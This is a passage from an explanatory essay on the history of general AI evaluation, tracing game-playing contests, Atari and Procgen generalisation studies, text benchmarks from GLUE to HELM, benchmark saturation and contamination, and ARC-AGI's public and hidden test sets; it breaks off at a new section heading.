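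They call the comparison one of "apples and oranges", since the learners had trained for hours on each game while the planners had a simulator and no training. The learners also trained on only one million frames, compared with the 200 million that had become normal for Atari. More training might have closed some of the gaps, but the results show that deep reinforcement learning had not already beaten GVGAI when the planning contests stopped.

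### AlphaZero's method in General Game Playing

GGP researchers used deep reinforcement learning even less. In 2020, four years after the last recorded championship, Goldwaser and Thielscher wrote that there had been almost no work on machine learning for GGP. They set out to adapt AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had reached the top level in chess, shogi and Go.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and predicts the winner. Like MuZero's, it trains on the results of a tree search as well as on final outcomes. AlphaZero requires a board game between two players who take turns, have equivalent roles and have opposed interests, and its designers shaped the network by hand for each game. A GGP program has to play games that may lack any of these features, without a network designed by hand for each one.

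Goldwaser and Thielscher replaced the prediction of a winner with an expected score for each player, so that players could cooperate. They also gave each player separate output layers on top of a shared network, which allowed for unequal roles, more than two players and simultaneous moves.

To avoid relying on a board, they used a program that converts the written rules into a "propositional network", a graph of true-or-false statements linked by logical operations. The graph is used to compute the next position and the next legal moves from the current position and a set of moves. The graphs for their test games had between 1,000 and 5,000 nodes, and the values of all the nodes were the neural network's input. They built the neural network by a fixed rule. Each layer had half as many units as the one before, down to 50, and each player's output layers then grew until they could cover that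 player's moves.

They also changed what the network learns to predict. For each position in a practice game, the target was

r × z + (1 − r) × q

where z is the player's final score, q is the search's estimate at that position, and r sets the balance. With r = 1, a single later blunder can make a good position look bad. With r = 0, the network learns faster at first but loses touch with actual results and forgets more. A value of 0.5 worked best in Connect-4, and they used it for every game.

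The opponent was UCT, the standard version of Monte Carlo tree search. Both programs had two seconds per move, and the first two moves were random so that the games would differ. The results varied a good deal:

- In Breakthrough, a two-player board game, the new program won 49 or 50 games out of 50 after 400 practice games, which took just over ten hours. Allowing both programs the same number of simulations, which gave UCT three to eight times as long to think, made little difference.
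- In Connect-4 it did clearly worse than in Breakthrough, although they had tuned its settings on a slightly larger Connect-4 board.
- In a three-player Pacman, where two ghosts chase one Pacman, it outperformed UCT. It learned to play the ghosts much better than Pacman, who needs a more complicated strategy.
- In Babel, where three players build a tower together, it never did better than UCT. Goldwaser and Thielscher suspect that three identical UCT players had an advantage because they tended to make matching moves.

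Goldwaser and Thielscher trained their method for around 30 hours on every game except Connect-4, which they ran for longer. Learning levelled off after about seven hours in Pacman and five in Babel. GGP contests typically allowed ten minutes between receiving the rules and the first move. In Breakthrough, one hour of training was enough to beat UCT comfortably, and Goldwaser and Thielscher thought faster code and more hardware could make useful training possible within ten minutes. This is plausible, since they used an ordinary desktop processor and one graphics card. But UCT was a baseline, and they did not play against WoodStock or any other recent champion, so their results don't show that the method would have won a championship.

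Others continued the work without a championship. In *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) connected self-play learning to Ludii, a system with more than 500 games, because researchers still had to program each game's rules and set the shape of the network themselves. In *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)*, Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2023) were still looking for quicker ways to build a suitable model from the rules.

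### OpenAI Universe: a large suite that ran too slowly

In late 2016, OpenAI tried a much bigger collection with *Universe*, a platform for measuring and training general intelligence on games, websites and other software. The first release had over 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and small tasks on web pages. A program saw the screen and sent keyboard and mouse events, as a person would, so OpenAI could add existing software without access to its code. Only a few hundred of the environments supplied a reward to learn from.

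OpenAI dropped Universe within about a year and a half and gave its reasons when it announced the *Retro Contest* (2018). It wrote that it had not been able to get good results from Universe. The environments ran only in real time and did not wait for the program to act, and the software that read the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. Running in real time severely limits methods that need so much practice. One copy of a Universe game would have taken more than ten years to provide the practice that MuZero had on each Atari game, and the only way to go faster was to run many copies at once.

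Like the contests, Universe ended before any program had mastered it. Its replacement, Gym Retro, went back to emulators, which can run faster than the original consoles. OpenAI launched Gym Retro with a contest on levels of Sonic the Hedgehog that entrants had not seen. Learning programs could practise for about 18 hours of game time on each test level, but OpenAI's baseline programs still scored far below people who had played each level for an hour. Gym Retro eventually covered about 1,000 games, and OpenAI archived its code in May 2026.

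### What ended the contests

No organiser of GGP or GVGAI seems to have given a public reason for stopping that is comparable to OpenAI's. Participants described many of the contests' problems, but the claim that these problems ended the contests is an inference.

A shortage of labour or money is a plausible reason these contests ended, though the evidence is circumstantial. GVGAI's organisers had to find new games for every event, and some of the practice and validation games came from students' coursework. GGP depended on Michael Genesereth at Stanford and his students, and offered a $10,000 prize. On a participants' forum, alandau (2013) described the competitors as mostly academic groups with a few hobbyists, and doubted that the work could be called anyone's occupation. A contest like this can end when a few people leave, but none of them has said that this happened.

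Another theory is that the big laboratories preferred famous single games. The dates fit, since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the year of the last known GGP championship. But GGP had little laboratory participation to lose, as its listed champions are all universities and individuals. GVGAI's organisers described competition from Atari games. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues noted that readers knew the Atari games and had some intuition for them, and Hu and colleagues complained that few papers used the GVGAI learning platform despite their efforts to make it easy to use.

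Progress was slow, as the organisers openly acknowledged and the record shows, but it is less clear whether this drove entrants away. The planning tracks attracted over 200 programs despite low win rates, while the learning track never had more than five entries at an event, even before there were any failures to discourage people from entering.

The best-supported explanation is that both contests suited search much better than neural networks. *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) notes that GGP's rule language has no built-in arithmetic or loops, which makes simulations slow, and that neural networks had had little success in GGP. GGP relied on written rules by design, because Genesereth's goal had always been software that could analyse laws and company rules, according to IEEE Spectrum. He also saw a role for learning, and called for "some balance" between a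 machine that starts with no knowledge and one that is told everything. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues, several of whom helped to run GVGAI, conceded that the contest had been "inferior to ALE" for testing learning programs and suggested that technical problems had kept strong entries away.

Yet fixing the interface did not attract machine learning researchers. From 2018 GVGAI worked with Gym and no longer limited training time, but that year's two entries came from a single group. In GGP, Goldwaser and Thielscher showed that a neural network could work from the formal rules. The larger obstacle was the ten-minute limit. They argued that a general player should not be held to one contest's time limits, and that a system which keeps improving with more time is valuable in itself. Removing the limit would have let deep learning programs compete, but the contest would then have tested how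 well a program plays after hours of practice instead of how well it handles a new game.

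## How language models moved evaluation to text

Deep learning programs needed hours of practice on each new game. For a language model, a developer trains one neural network in advance on a huge collection of text, and anyone can then give it a new task by describing the task in words.

### A new task from a few examples

A language model predicts how a text continues. The first and longest stage of its training, on general text, is called pretraining. Before 2020, researchers usually then fine-tuned the model by training it further on thousands of solved examples of one task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so each task had its own version of the model, much as Pong and Skiing each had their own Atari network.

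In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 without fine-tuning, keeping all 175 billion of its weights fixed. In a few-shot test, the model receives a prompt, a single text containing several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, sometimes with an instruction at the start. The model's answer is the text it writes next. A prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples, because GPT-3 can take in only 2,048 tokens at once (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). Brown and colleagues also tested the model with a single example and with only an instruction.

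One prompt tests whether GPT-3 can use a word it has just learned. It defines a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and gives an example sentence about seeing some very cute whatpus. It then defines doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and stops where an example sentence should begin. GPT-3 wrote one about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

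It is hard to tell how much the model learns from such examples. In one type of puzzle, it had to remove stray symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after 100. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appears to learn to solve such puzzles during the test, but they left open whether few-shot learning in general means learning a new task or recognising one from pretraining.

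Either way, the method made broad tests much easier to build. Adding a task took little more than writing the questions, because nobody had to collect a training set or train a model for it. The largest text suite had nine tasks in 2018 and 204 in 2022.

### Text suites from GLUE to HELM

The first of these suites, *GLUE*, came from the era of fine-tuning. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence implies another. They wanted to encourage language understanding that is "not exclusive to a single task, genre, or dataset", so they included tasks with little training data, on which a model would need knowledge from elsewhere. A system's overall score is the average of its scores on the nine tasks.

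GLUE remained a useful test for little more than a year. By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) judged in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although models still did far worse than people on GLUE's accompanying set of hand-written logic and language problems.

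The replacement, SuperGLUE, has eight tasks, chosen after a call for proposals drew about 30 from other researchers. Each task had to be too hard for systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. The SuperGLUE paper describes the benchmark as a hard-to-game measure of progress toward general-purpose language understanding. All eight tasks count equally because the developers had no fair way to weight them differently. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8, slightly better than BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on the full training data, but well below the best fine-tuned system's 89.0. On one task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

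A fine-tuned Microsoft model passed the human average on SuperGLUE on 29 December 2020, about 20 months after the benchmark's release. *DeBERTa* (2020) gives its score as 89.9, against 89.8 for people. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task, and the model was ahead on three tasks and behind on five. Its biggest lead was on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, where it scored 76 and people scored 67. Without that task, people would have averaged 93.1 and the model 91.9, so one task decided the comparison, just as one game, Zaxxon, had distorted the early Atari averages.

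*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) questions how GLUE and SuperGLUE became general markers of progress. Calling a set of tasks a test of general understanding suggests that success on them is progress toward general understanding as a whole. Schaul and colleagues had conceded a similar point about games.

The next suite, known as MMLU, was far broader. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and physics. In one question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "No salesmen" sign and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway, and the test-taker must decide whether he can claim damages. To score a model such as GPT-3, researchers show it up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new one. Its answer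 is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability.

Hendrycks and colleagues remark that the number of subjects in MMLU, 57, is also the number of Atari games, and cite Bellemare and colleagues, but they don't say whether they chose the number for that reason. The remark shows that they knew of the Atari suite, but it is weak evidence that they borrowed its design, since the two groups share no members and MMLU uses no games or code from the suite.

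GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. As with Atari, how the model compares with people depends on which people are chosen. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge scored 34.5%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score 89.8%. They expected the breadth of the test to make it "an enduring and informative goalpost". In March 2023, two and a half years later, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

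For BIG-bench (2022), 450 people from 132 institutions produced 204 tasks in areas such as mathematics, linguistics and common sense, and tried to make them too hard for existing models, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by one of the contributors. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that anyone could submit a task and that reviewers checked each one against ten criteria. The organisers hoped to measure the breadth of current models and predict what future ones could do. They rescaled the scores so that a human expert would come close to 100. The best models averaged less than 20 at first, as *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports.

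Researchers soon narrowed BIG-bench to a subset of 23 tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they removed, among others, every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. GPT-4 went on to match or beat people on 17 of the 23. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) excluded the full suite from their study of saturation, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, because they lacked enough up-to-date results. Developers may simply have stopped running all 204 tasks, in which case BIG-bench resembles the abandoned game contests more than it resembles the Atari suite.

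*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, which has 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language. Its seven kinds of measurement include accuracy, bias, toxicity and speed. HELM covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and measurement, and the paper lists important evaluations that are still missing. This is a more modest claim to generality than GLUE's. It also means that HELM has no single ceiling for a model to reach, although models can still reach the ceiling on individual scenarios.

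### What it costs to run each kind of test

Toromanoff and colleagues estimated that a full Atari run took more than a year of processor time, whereas MMLU requires no training. Even if every prompt filled GPT-3's context window, the 14,079 test questions would total 29 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 processed during pretraining.

| | Atari suite | MMLU, with GPT-3 |
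|---|---|---|
| Training for the test | Usually 200 million frames per game | None |
| Time or computation | About a week per game on one graphics processor | At most 29 million tokens to read |
| Interface | Images in, joystick actions out, thousands of times per game | One text in, one letter out |
| Unit of score | Different in every game, so researchers rescale it | Share of correct answers |
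| Choices that affect the score | Time limits, sticky actions, signals for lost lives | Number of examples, wording of the prompt |

Text suites are cheap to run, but pretraining the models they test is extremely expensive. Brown and colleagues discovered a fault in GPT-3's training data and left it in because they could not afford to train the model again. But the same pretrained model can be tested on every text suite, and outsiders can run the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues, who all worked at universities, had no means of building GPT-3, but they could test it over the internet through OpenAI's programming interface.

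Text scores are easier to compare than Atari scores, but they also depend on how the test is run. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 37.7% with no examples and 43.9% with a few. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues often tried different numbers of examples on practice data and used the best number for the final test. Atari papers had similar inconsistencies, but a researcher who doubts a text score can usually repeat the test under other conditions without months of computation.

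### Gato: a language model's design applied to games

Progress in language modelling soon influenced work on games. It inspired Gato, a DeepMind system that uses a single network for games, text, images and robotics, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato converts all its data into tokens, including screen images, button presses and robot arm movements. The network then predicts the next token, which may be part of a word or part of an action.

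Gato learned its games by imitating other agents rather than by trial and error. For most of its 604 tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning, then trained Gato on the better recordings. Training took about four days on a large array of Google's TPU v3 chips. On over 450 tasks, Gato scored more than half as well as the specialist, on a scale where random behaviour counts as zero. It also matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games.

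Gato reached human level in fewer games than Agent57, but it was general in a sense that Agent57 was not, because the same network could also write captions and stack blocks. This breadth lowered its Atari scores. A version of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven, the specialist agents it copied were themselves below human level.

Games outside Gato's training were much harder for it. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks from training, including the Atari game Boxing. They had hoped to teach Gato a new task by putting a demonstration in the prompt, as Brown and colleagues had done with text. But Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at once, and a single image could use more than 100 of them, so the prompt held just a few moments of play. In early trials on new environments, prompting made no significant difference.

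Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. In two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and assembling parts, pretraining on all the data gave the best results. In a 3D game about collecting apples, pretraining only on other games from the same collection worked just as well. In Boxing, no form of pretraining helped, and a network trained from scratch seemed to do better. They suspect that Boxing looks too different from the other data.

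Pretraining did help when the new task resembled the old ones. Every robot demonstration in Gato's training data showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot, while a network trained only on the new task succeeded 0.5% of the time. Gato could build on familiar skills, but it could not play an unfamiliar game well within minutes, as GGP had required. Its short memory may partly explain this failure, so the result for this small 2022 model does not apply to every later one.

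### Evidence that attention moved

No large laboratory seems to have published its reasons for giving less attention to games, so the evidence for a shift is indirect. OpenAI ran its Sonic contest in 2018, and two years later it reported GPT-3's results on more than two dozen text datasets. DeepMind based the design of Gato on language models. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports all came out after GPT-3, so they don't show which tests developers used before it.

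Reinforcement learning researchers kept using Atari, but developers changed how they demonstrated that their most prominent systems were general. Low cost probably contributed to this change. A single language model could also already do many tasks, and a test with many written tasks was the natural way to show that.

### What text suites left out

In a game, each move changes the situation, and a player who doesn't know the rules has to experiment to discover them. A model taking MMLU answers each multiple-choice question once, and its answer doesn't affect what it sees next. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the multiple-choice format because free-form writing is notoriously difficult to score, while these answers can be scored by counting how many are correct.

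Text suites also lost much of the control over practice that game tests had. GGP had a start clock, and Atari researchers could report how many frames an agent had played. Researchers running a few-shot test can report how many examples are in the prompt, but the test doesn't limit the pretraining data. GLUE and SuperGLUE supplied a fixed training set for each task, the smallest with 250 examples, but also allowed unlimited pretraining.

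Large-scale pretraining also made it difficult to guarantee that a task was new. The organisers of General Video Game AI wrote new games for each event, but MMLU's questions came from freely available websites that might also be in a model's training data. Some overlap is intended, since MMLU is meant to test knowledge that a model picked up from the internet. But a model that has seen a medical exam question with its answer can get it right without knowing the medicine.

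Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in. They then flagged every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. This flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks. Leaving out the flagged examples rarely changed the score by much, so contamination probably inflated few of the results. But several tests based on Wikipedia were almost entirely in the training data, so Brown and colleagues dropped them. They also flagged 29% of the examples in PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Its answers were secret, but the people who wrote its questions had used web pages that were also in the training data. GPT-3 did about three points worse on the rest of PIQA. Brown and colleagues suspected that the remaining questions were harder, but could not prove it.

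Supporters of text suites can reply that written knowledge and reasoning are much closer to what people want from an AI system than skill at Seaquest. Brown and colleagues cite correcting grammar and critiquing a short story as useful tasks for which a training set would be hard to collect. HELM's designers chose several scenarios because they match real applications, and MMLU includes practice questions for exams that doctors take.

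This is a good argument for testing models on text, but a weaker one for using multiple-choice questions. Users rarely supply four possible answers, and a model that can state a rule may not be able to apply it. GPT-3, for example, could complete a list of the order of operations in arithmetic, but continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Many useful tasks also take several steps, with a chance to notice and correct mistakes. Game tests had required this kind of interaction, though their subject matter was less useful.

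### How quickly text benchmarks wear out

GLUE and SuperGLUE each became saturated in less than two years, and more recent benchmarks face the same problem. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old, and found that nearly half were saturated. Saturation was more common among the older ones.

To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the uncertainty in that gap. Calling the result R, their saturation index is

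S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. The uncertainty normally shrinks as a test gets longer, but Akhtar and colleagues weaken this effect by using the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

Using the square root of the number of questions changes the index considerably. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. With the square root, the test counts as only 100 questions, the uncertainty is about 4 percentage points and the index is 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the uncertainty is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When they used the full number of questions for their 60 benchmarks, the ranking by saturation stayed similar,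 but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the exact share of benchmarks counted as saturated.

The index can also be high when all the top models do badly, as entrants did in the General Video Game AI learning track. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that the test may become useful again when better methods arrive.

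The study also looked for features that help a benchmark last. Benchmarks compiled by experts held up better, while keeping the test questions private made little difference. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit.

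## Hidden tasks: from unseen games to private test sets

General Video Game AI (GVGAI) tested programs on secret games, but a language model may already have read a text suite's questions during pretraining. One remedy is to use held-out tasks, which examiners keep from the system and its developers until they score it. But keeping a task secret only ensures that nobody has seen that exact task. A secret multiplication problem is not difficult for a system that has practised a million others, so the value of a hidden test also depends on how much its tasks differ from the material available for practice.

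### Three degrees of novelty

A hidden task can be new to different degrees:

- It can be a new instance of a known task, such as a freshly generated level of a platform game that the system has already practised. Only the layout changes.
- It can be a new task of a known kind, such as a GVGAI game. Entrants knew that they would face a simple arcade game on a grid, but not what the objects did or how to win.
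- It can be unlike anything published. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 collection of small games without instructions, attempt this by building most of the games on different ideas from the public ones and keeping them secret.

Even in the last case, developers know some things in advance, such as the grid size and the available actions. How novel a task is therefore depends on what the system has practised and what its developers know.

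In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, makes a similar distinction. He uses "local generalization" to mean handling new examples of a well-defined task. "Broad generalization" covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not foresee, and "extreme generalization" extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

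Chollet also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its developer, Evans, knew what such puzzles looked like, so he could work out how to solve them and write the method into the program. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen before. Pell used the same reasoning in 1992 to argue for contests with unknown games.

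### New levels of the same game

Atari agents were scored on the same games they practised on, so their scores could not measure how well they would cope with a slightly different game. Researchers at OpenAI made a platform game called CoinRun to measure this. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

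In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on different numbers of levels. Most agents had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while one got a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers then turned learning off and tested the agents on levels none had seen. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five repetitions. The small network has the same design as the one in the 2015 version of DQN.

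| Practice levels | Small network, practice levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, practice levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 practice levels, both networks scored almost perfectly on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network nearly closed this gap with 4,000 practice levels. The smaller network still had a gap of 1.7 percentage points with 16,000, and the gap had shrunk partly because the network did worse on its practice levels.

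The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, the agent sees only the squares around it. After practising on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap closed only when it practised on about 128,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that agents need far more training environments than earlier studies had given them.

They also tried to narrow the gap without adding levels. Standard techniques against memorisation helped, such as covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles during training. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these, though those runs were also twice as long as most of the others.

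Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with Procgen, a suite of 16 games with level generators. The agents practised for 200 million steps, as in Atari research, on between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with few practice levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Because this experiment takes so much computation, the Procgen team recommend using 500 practice levels per game, about where agents start to cope with unseen levels.

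One of their experiments imitated Atari training. Agents always started on the same first level, moved to the next when they succeeded, and started again when they failed. They became competent at the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth. The researchers then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

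This casts some doubt on Atari scores. Machado and colleagues had shown with sticky actions that DQN responds to the screen, but an agent that responds to the screen may still have learned only the few situations it keeps meeting. Cobbe and colleagues therefore consider sticky actions a superficial remedy. However, the experiment only imitated the Atari set-up, so it doesn't measure how much any particular Atari agent had memorised.

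### New games of a familiar kind

The organisers of a 2020 contest made four extra games for Procgen and never showed them to entrants (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). Entrants had to submit code for training a network rather than a trained network, and the organisers ran it separately on each game, for 8 million steps and up to two hours on one graphics processor. A learning program could therefore practise on a game that its developers knew nothing about, which the short start clock in General Game Playing had made almost impossible.

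The ten finalists' programs had to learn all 20 games. In one ranking, they could practise on only 200 levels of each game before being tested on 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The other ranking had no limit on practice levels. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible result, the winning team scored 0.61 with the limit and 0.77 without it. All ten finalists did worse with the limit, and so did the organisers' example program, which fell from 0.37 to 0.20.

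These averages are a better measure of performance on new levels than on new games. The hidden games made up half the score in the second round but a fifth in the final, so the final ranking mostly reflects games that entrants could study. The programs also learned each hidden game before being scored on it. The contest therefore tested whether a training method worked on a game its developers hadn't seen, whereas the GVGAI planning track had tested finished programs on unseen games.

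Chollet had criticised CoinRun in 2019 for testing only local generalization, and noted that anyone could use its level generator to produce as much practice material as they wanted. He proposed instead that an independent examiner create variants of a game with different rules and keep them secret from the developers. A weaker version would add new characters to Dota 2, a team battle game. OpenAI's Dota 2 program had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beaten top players, but it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the program being opened to the public, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

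Chollet's objection conflicts with Pell's preference for a public generator. Such a generator was fairly safe in 1992, when programs learned little from playing themselves. But a deep learning program can practise on millions of generated games, so developers can now use the generator to train their programs for the test without limit.

### ARC's public and hidden sets

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and must apply the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle follows its own rule, so a hidden puzzle is a new task of a known kind. People wrote the puzzles by hand because Chollet feared that if a single program generated them, a developer could solve the whole test by reverse-engineering the program.

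In 2019 Chollet published 800 puzzles and kept 200 private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the series and divides its hidden tasks into two groups. The table combines figures from Chollet's 2019 paper, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its newest test.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
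|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 800 puzzles | – | 200 puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least 400 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 120 puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

The Foundation needs two hidden groups of tasks because testing a commercial model requires sending tasks to the company's servers, and the company could in principle keep a copy. It uses the semi-private tasks for these tests and accepts that those tasks may leak. For ARC-AGI-2, it also used them for provisional rankings during a competition. The fully private tasks determine the final competition results, and for ARC-AGI-3 the Foundation shares them with very few partners.

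GVGAI had divided its games in almost the same way, but entrants sent in their programs, so the organizers didn't have to send out the hidden games.

### How practice on generated tasks defeats a hidden set

A hidden set can stop working even if nobody sees a task from it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer asks a language model to invent puzzles similar to the public ones and solve them. A separate program can check the solutions because ARC puzzles have exact answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the process. If the hidden puzzles are similar to the public ones, then after millions of generated puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle will closely resemble something in the training data.

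The CoinRun results show the same effect on a small scale. After practising on 16,000 levels, the deeper network did almost as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. For the CoinRun team this was a success, because they wanted agents that could play any level of the game. But a test meant to measure how a system handles unfamiliar material no longer does so once the system has practised enough on similar material.

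Chollet had illustrated the problem with a system that stores situations with their correct responses. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. Such a system generalises very little, yet with unlimited training data it could master any video game, because it would always find a close match.

This makes contamination much harder to detect. A search for matching text, like the one Brown and colleagues ran on GPT-3's training data, would not detect training on generated puzzles, because none of them needs to match a hidden puzzle exactly. Such training may also help explain why Akhtar and colleagues found little benefit from keeping test questions private, though their sample included very few private benchmarks.

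Developers can legitimately train on generated puzzles if they are open about it. NVARC, the team that won the Foundation's 2025 competition, relied heavily on generated data and also trained its model further on the examples in each test puzzle. It solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so generated data was far from enough to master the hidden set, at least for a fairly small model under the competition's limits on computation. A large laboratory could generate much more data.

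### Gemini 3 and the unstated colour code

The Foundation believes that training on ARC-like material has inflated scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. ARC Prize (2025) first made this claim in its review of that year's results. The main published evidence for the claim is a short extract from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model.

The Foundation's test program sends each puzzle as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or explaining that the digits stand for colours. Yet Gemini wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would both be correct only once in 90 attempts, and the model had no obvious reason to mention colours at all. This is strong evidence that it had learned ARC's colour code during training.

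The model's recognition of the format is much weaker evidence that training inflated its score. Chollet put hundreds of ARC puzzles online in 2019, and researchers have written about them ever since. A model trained on a large share of the internet could pick up the colour code from public puzzles, software and articles, even if its developer never targeted the test. The Foundation also published its training puzzles for people to practise on. A model could recognise the format after seeing a few hundred public puzzles or millions of generated ones, and the extract doesn't show which it saw. Nothing in the extract suggests that any private puzzle leaked.

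ARC Prize wrote that it could not tell whether the overfitting was intentional, and Chollet and colleagues added in January 2026 that they could not measure how much it helped. The later *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes training on millions of generated puzzles as one possible route, but does not document any laboratory doing this for a commercial model.

Better reasoning could also explain the rising scores. The Foundation says recent models have some ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, and regards this as real progress. The two explanations can both be true, since a model that reasons well can make more use of familiar material. The Foundation also had a reason to emphasise the old format's weaknesses, because it was about to introduce a new one. However, it had published many of the results that made the old format look successful.

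The Foundation could test this directly by changing the format of the tasks without changing their logic. It could assign the digits to colours differently, or replace them with arbitrary symbols, and run the same model on both versions. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model depends on its familiarity with ARC. A similar score would rule out dependence on the colour code, but the model could still have practised the underlying rules.

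### Making hidden tasks unlike the public ones

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3's hidden tasks to differ in substance from the public ones. The 25 public games demonstrate the format and are deliberately easier. The 110 hidden games cover a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap. A developer who generated millions of games like the public ones would therefore get less useful practice than with ARC-AGI-2, whose public puzzles greatly outnumbered its private ones.

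The Foundation also refuses to treat scores on the public games as a measure of progress. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. Machado and colleagues had made a similar point about Atari with the Brute.

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are both less familiar and harder than the public ones, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a model does well on the public games and badly on the hidden ones, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty. CoinRun didn't have this problem because its practice and test levels came from the same generator, so any difference in scores came from memorisation.

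### What secrecy costs

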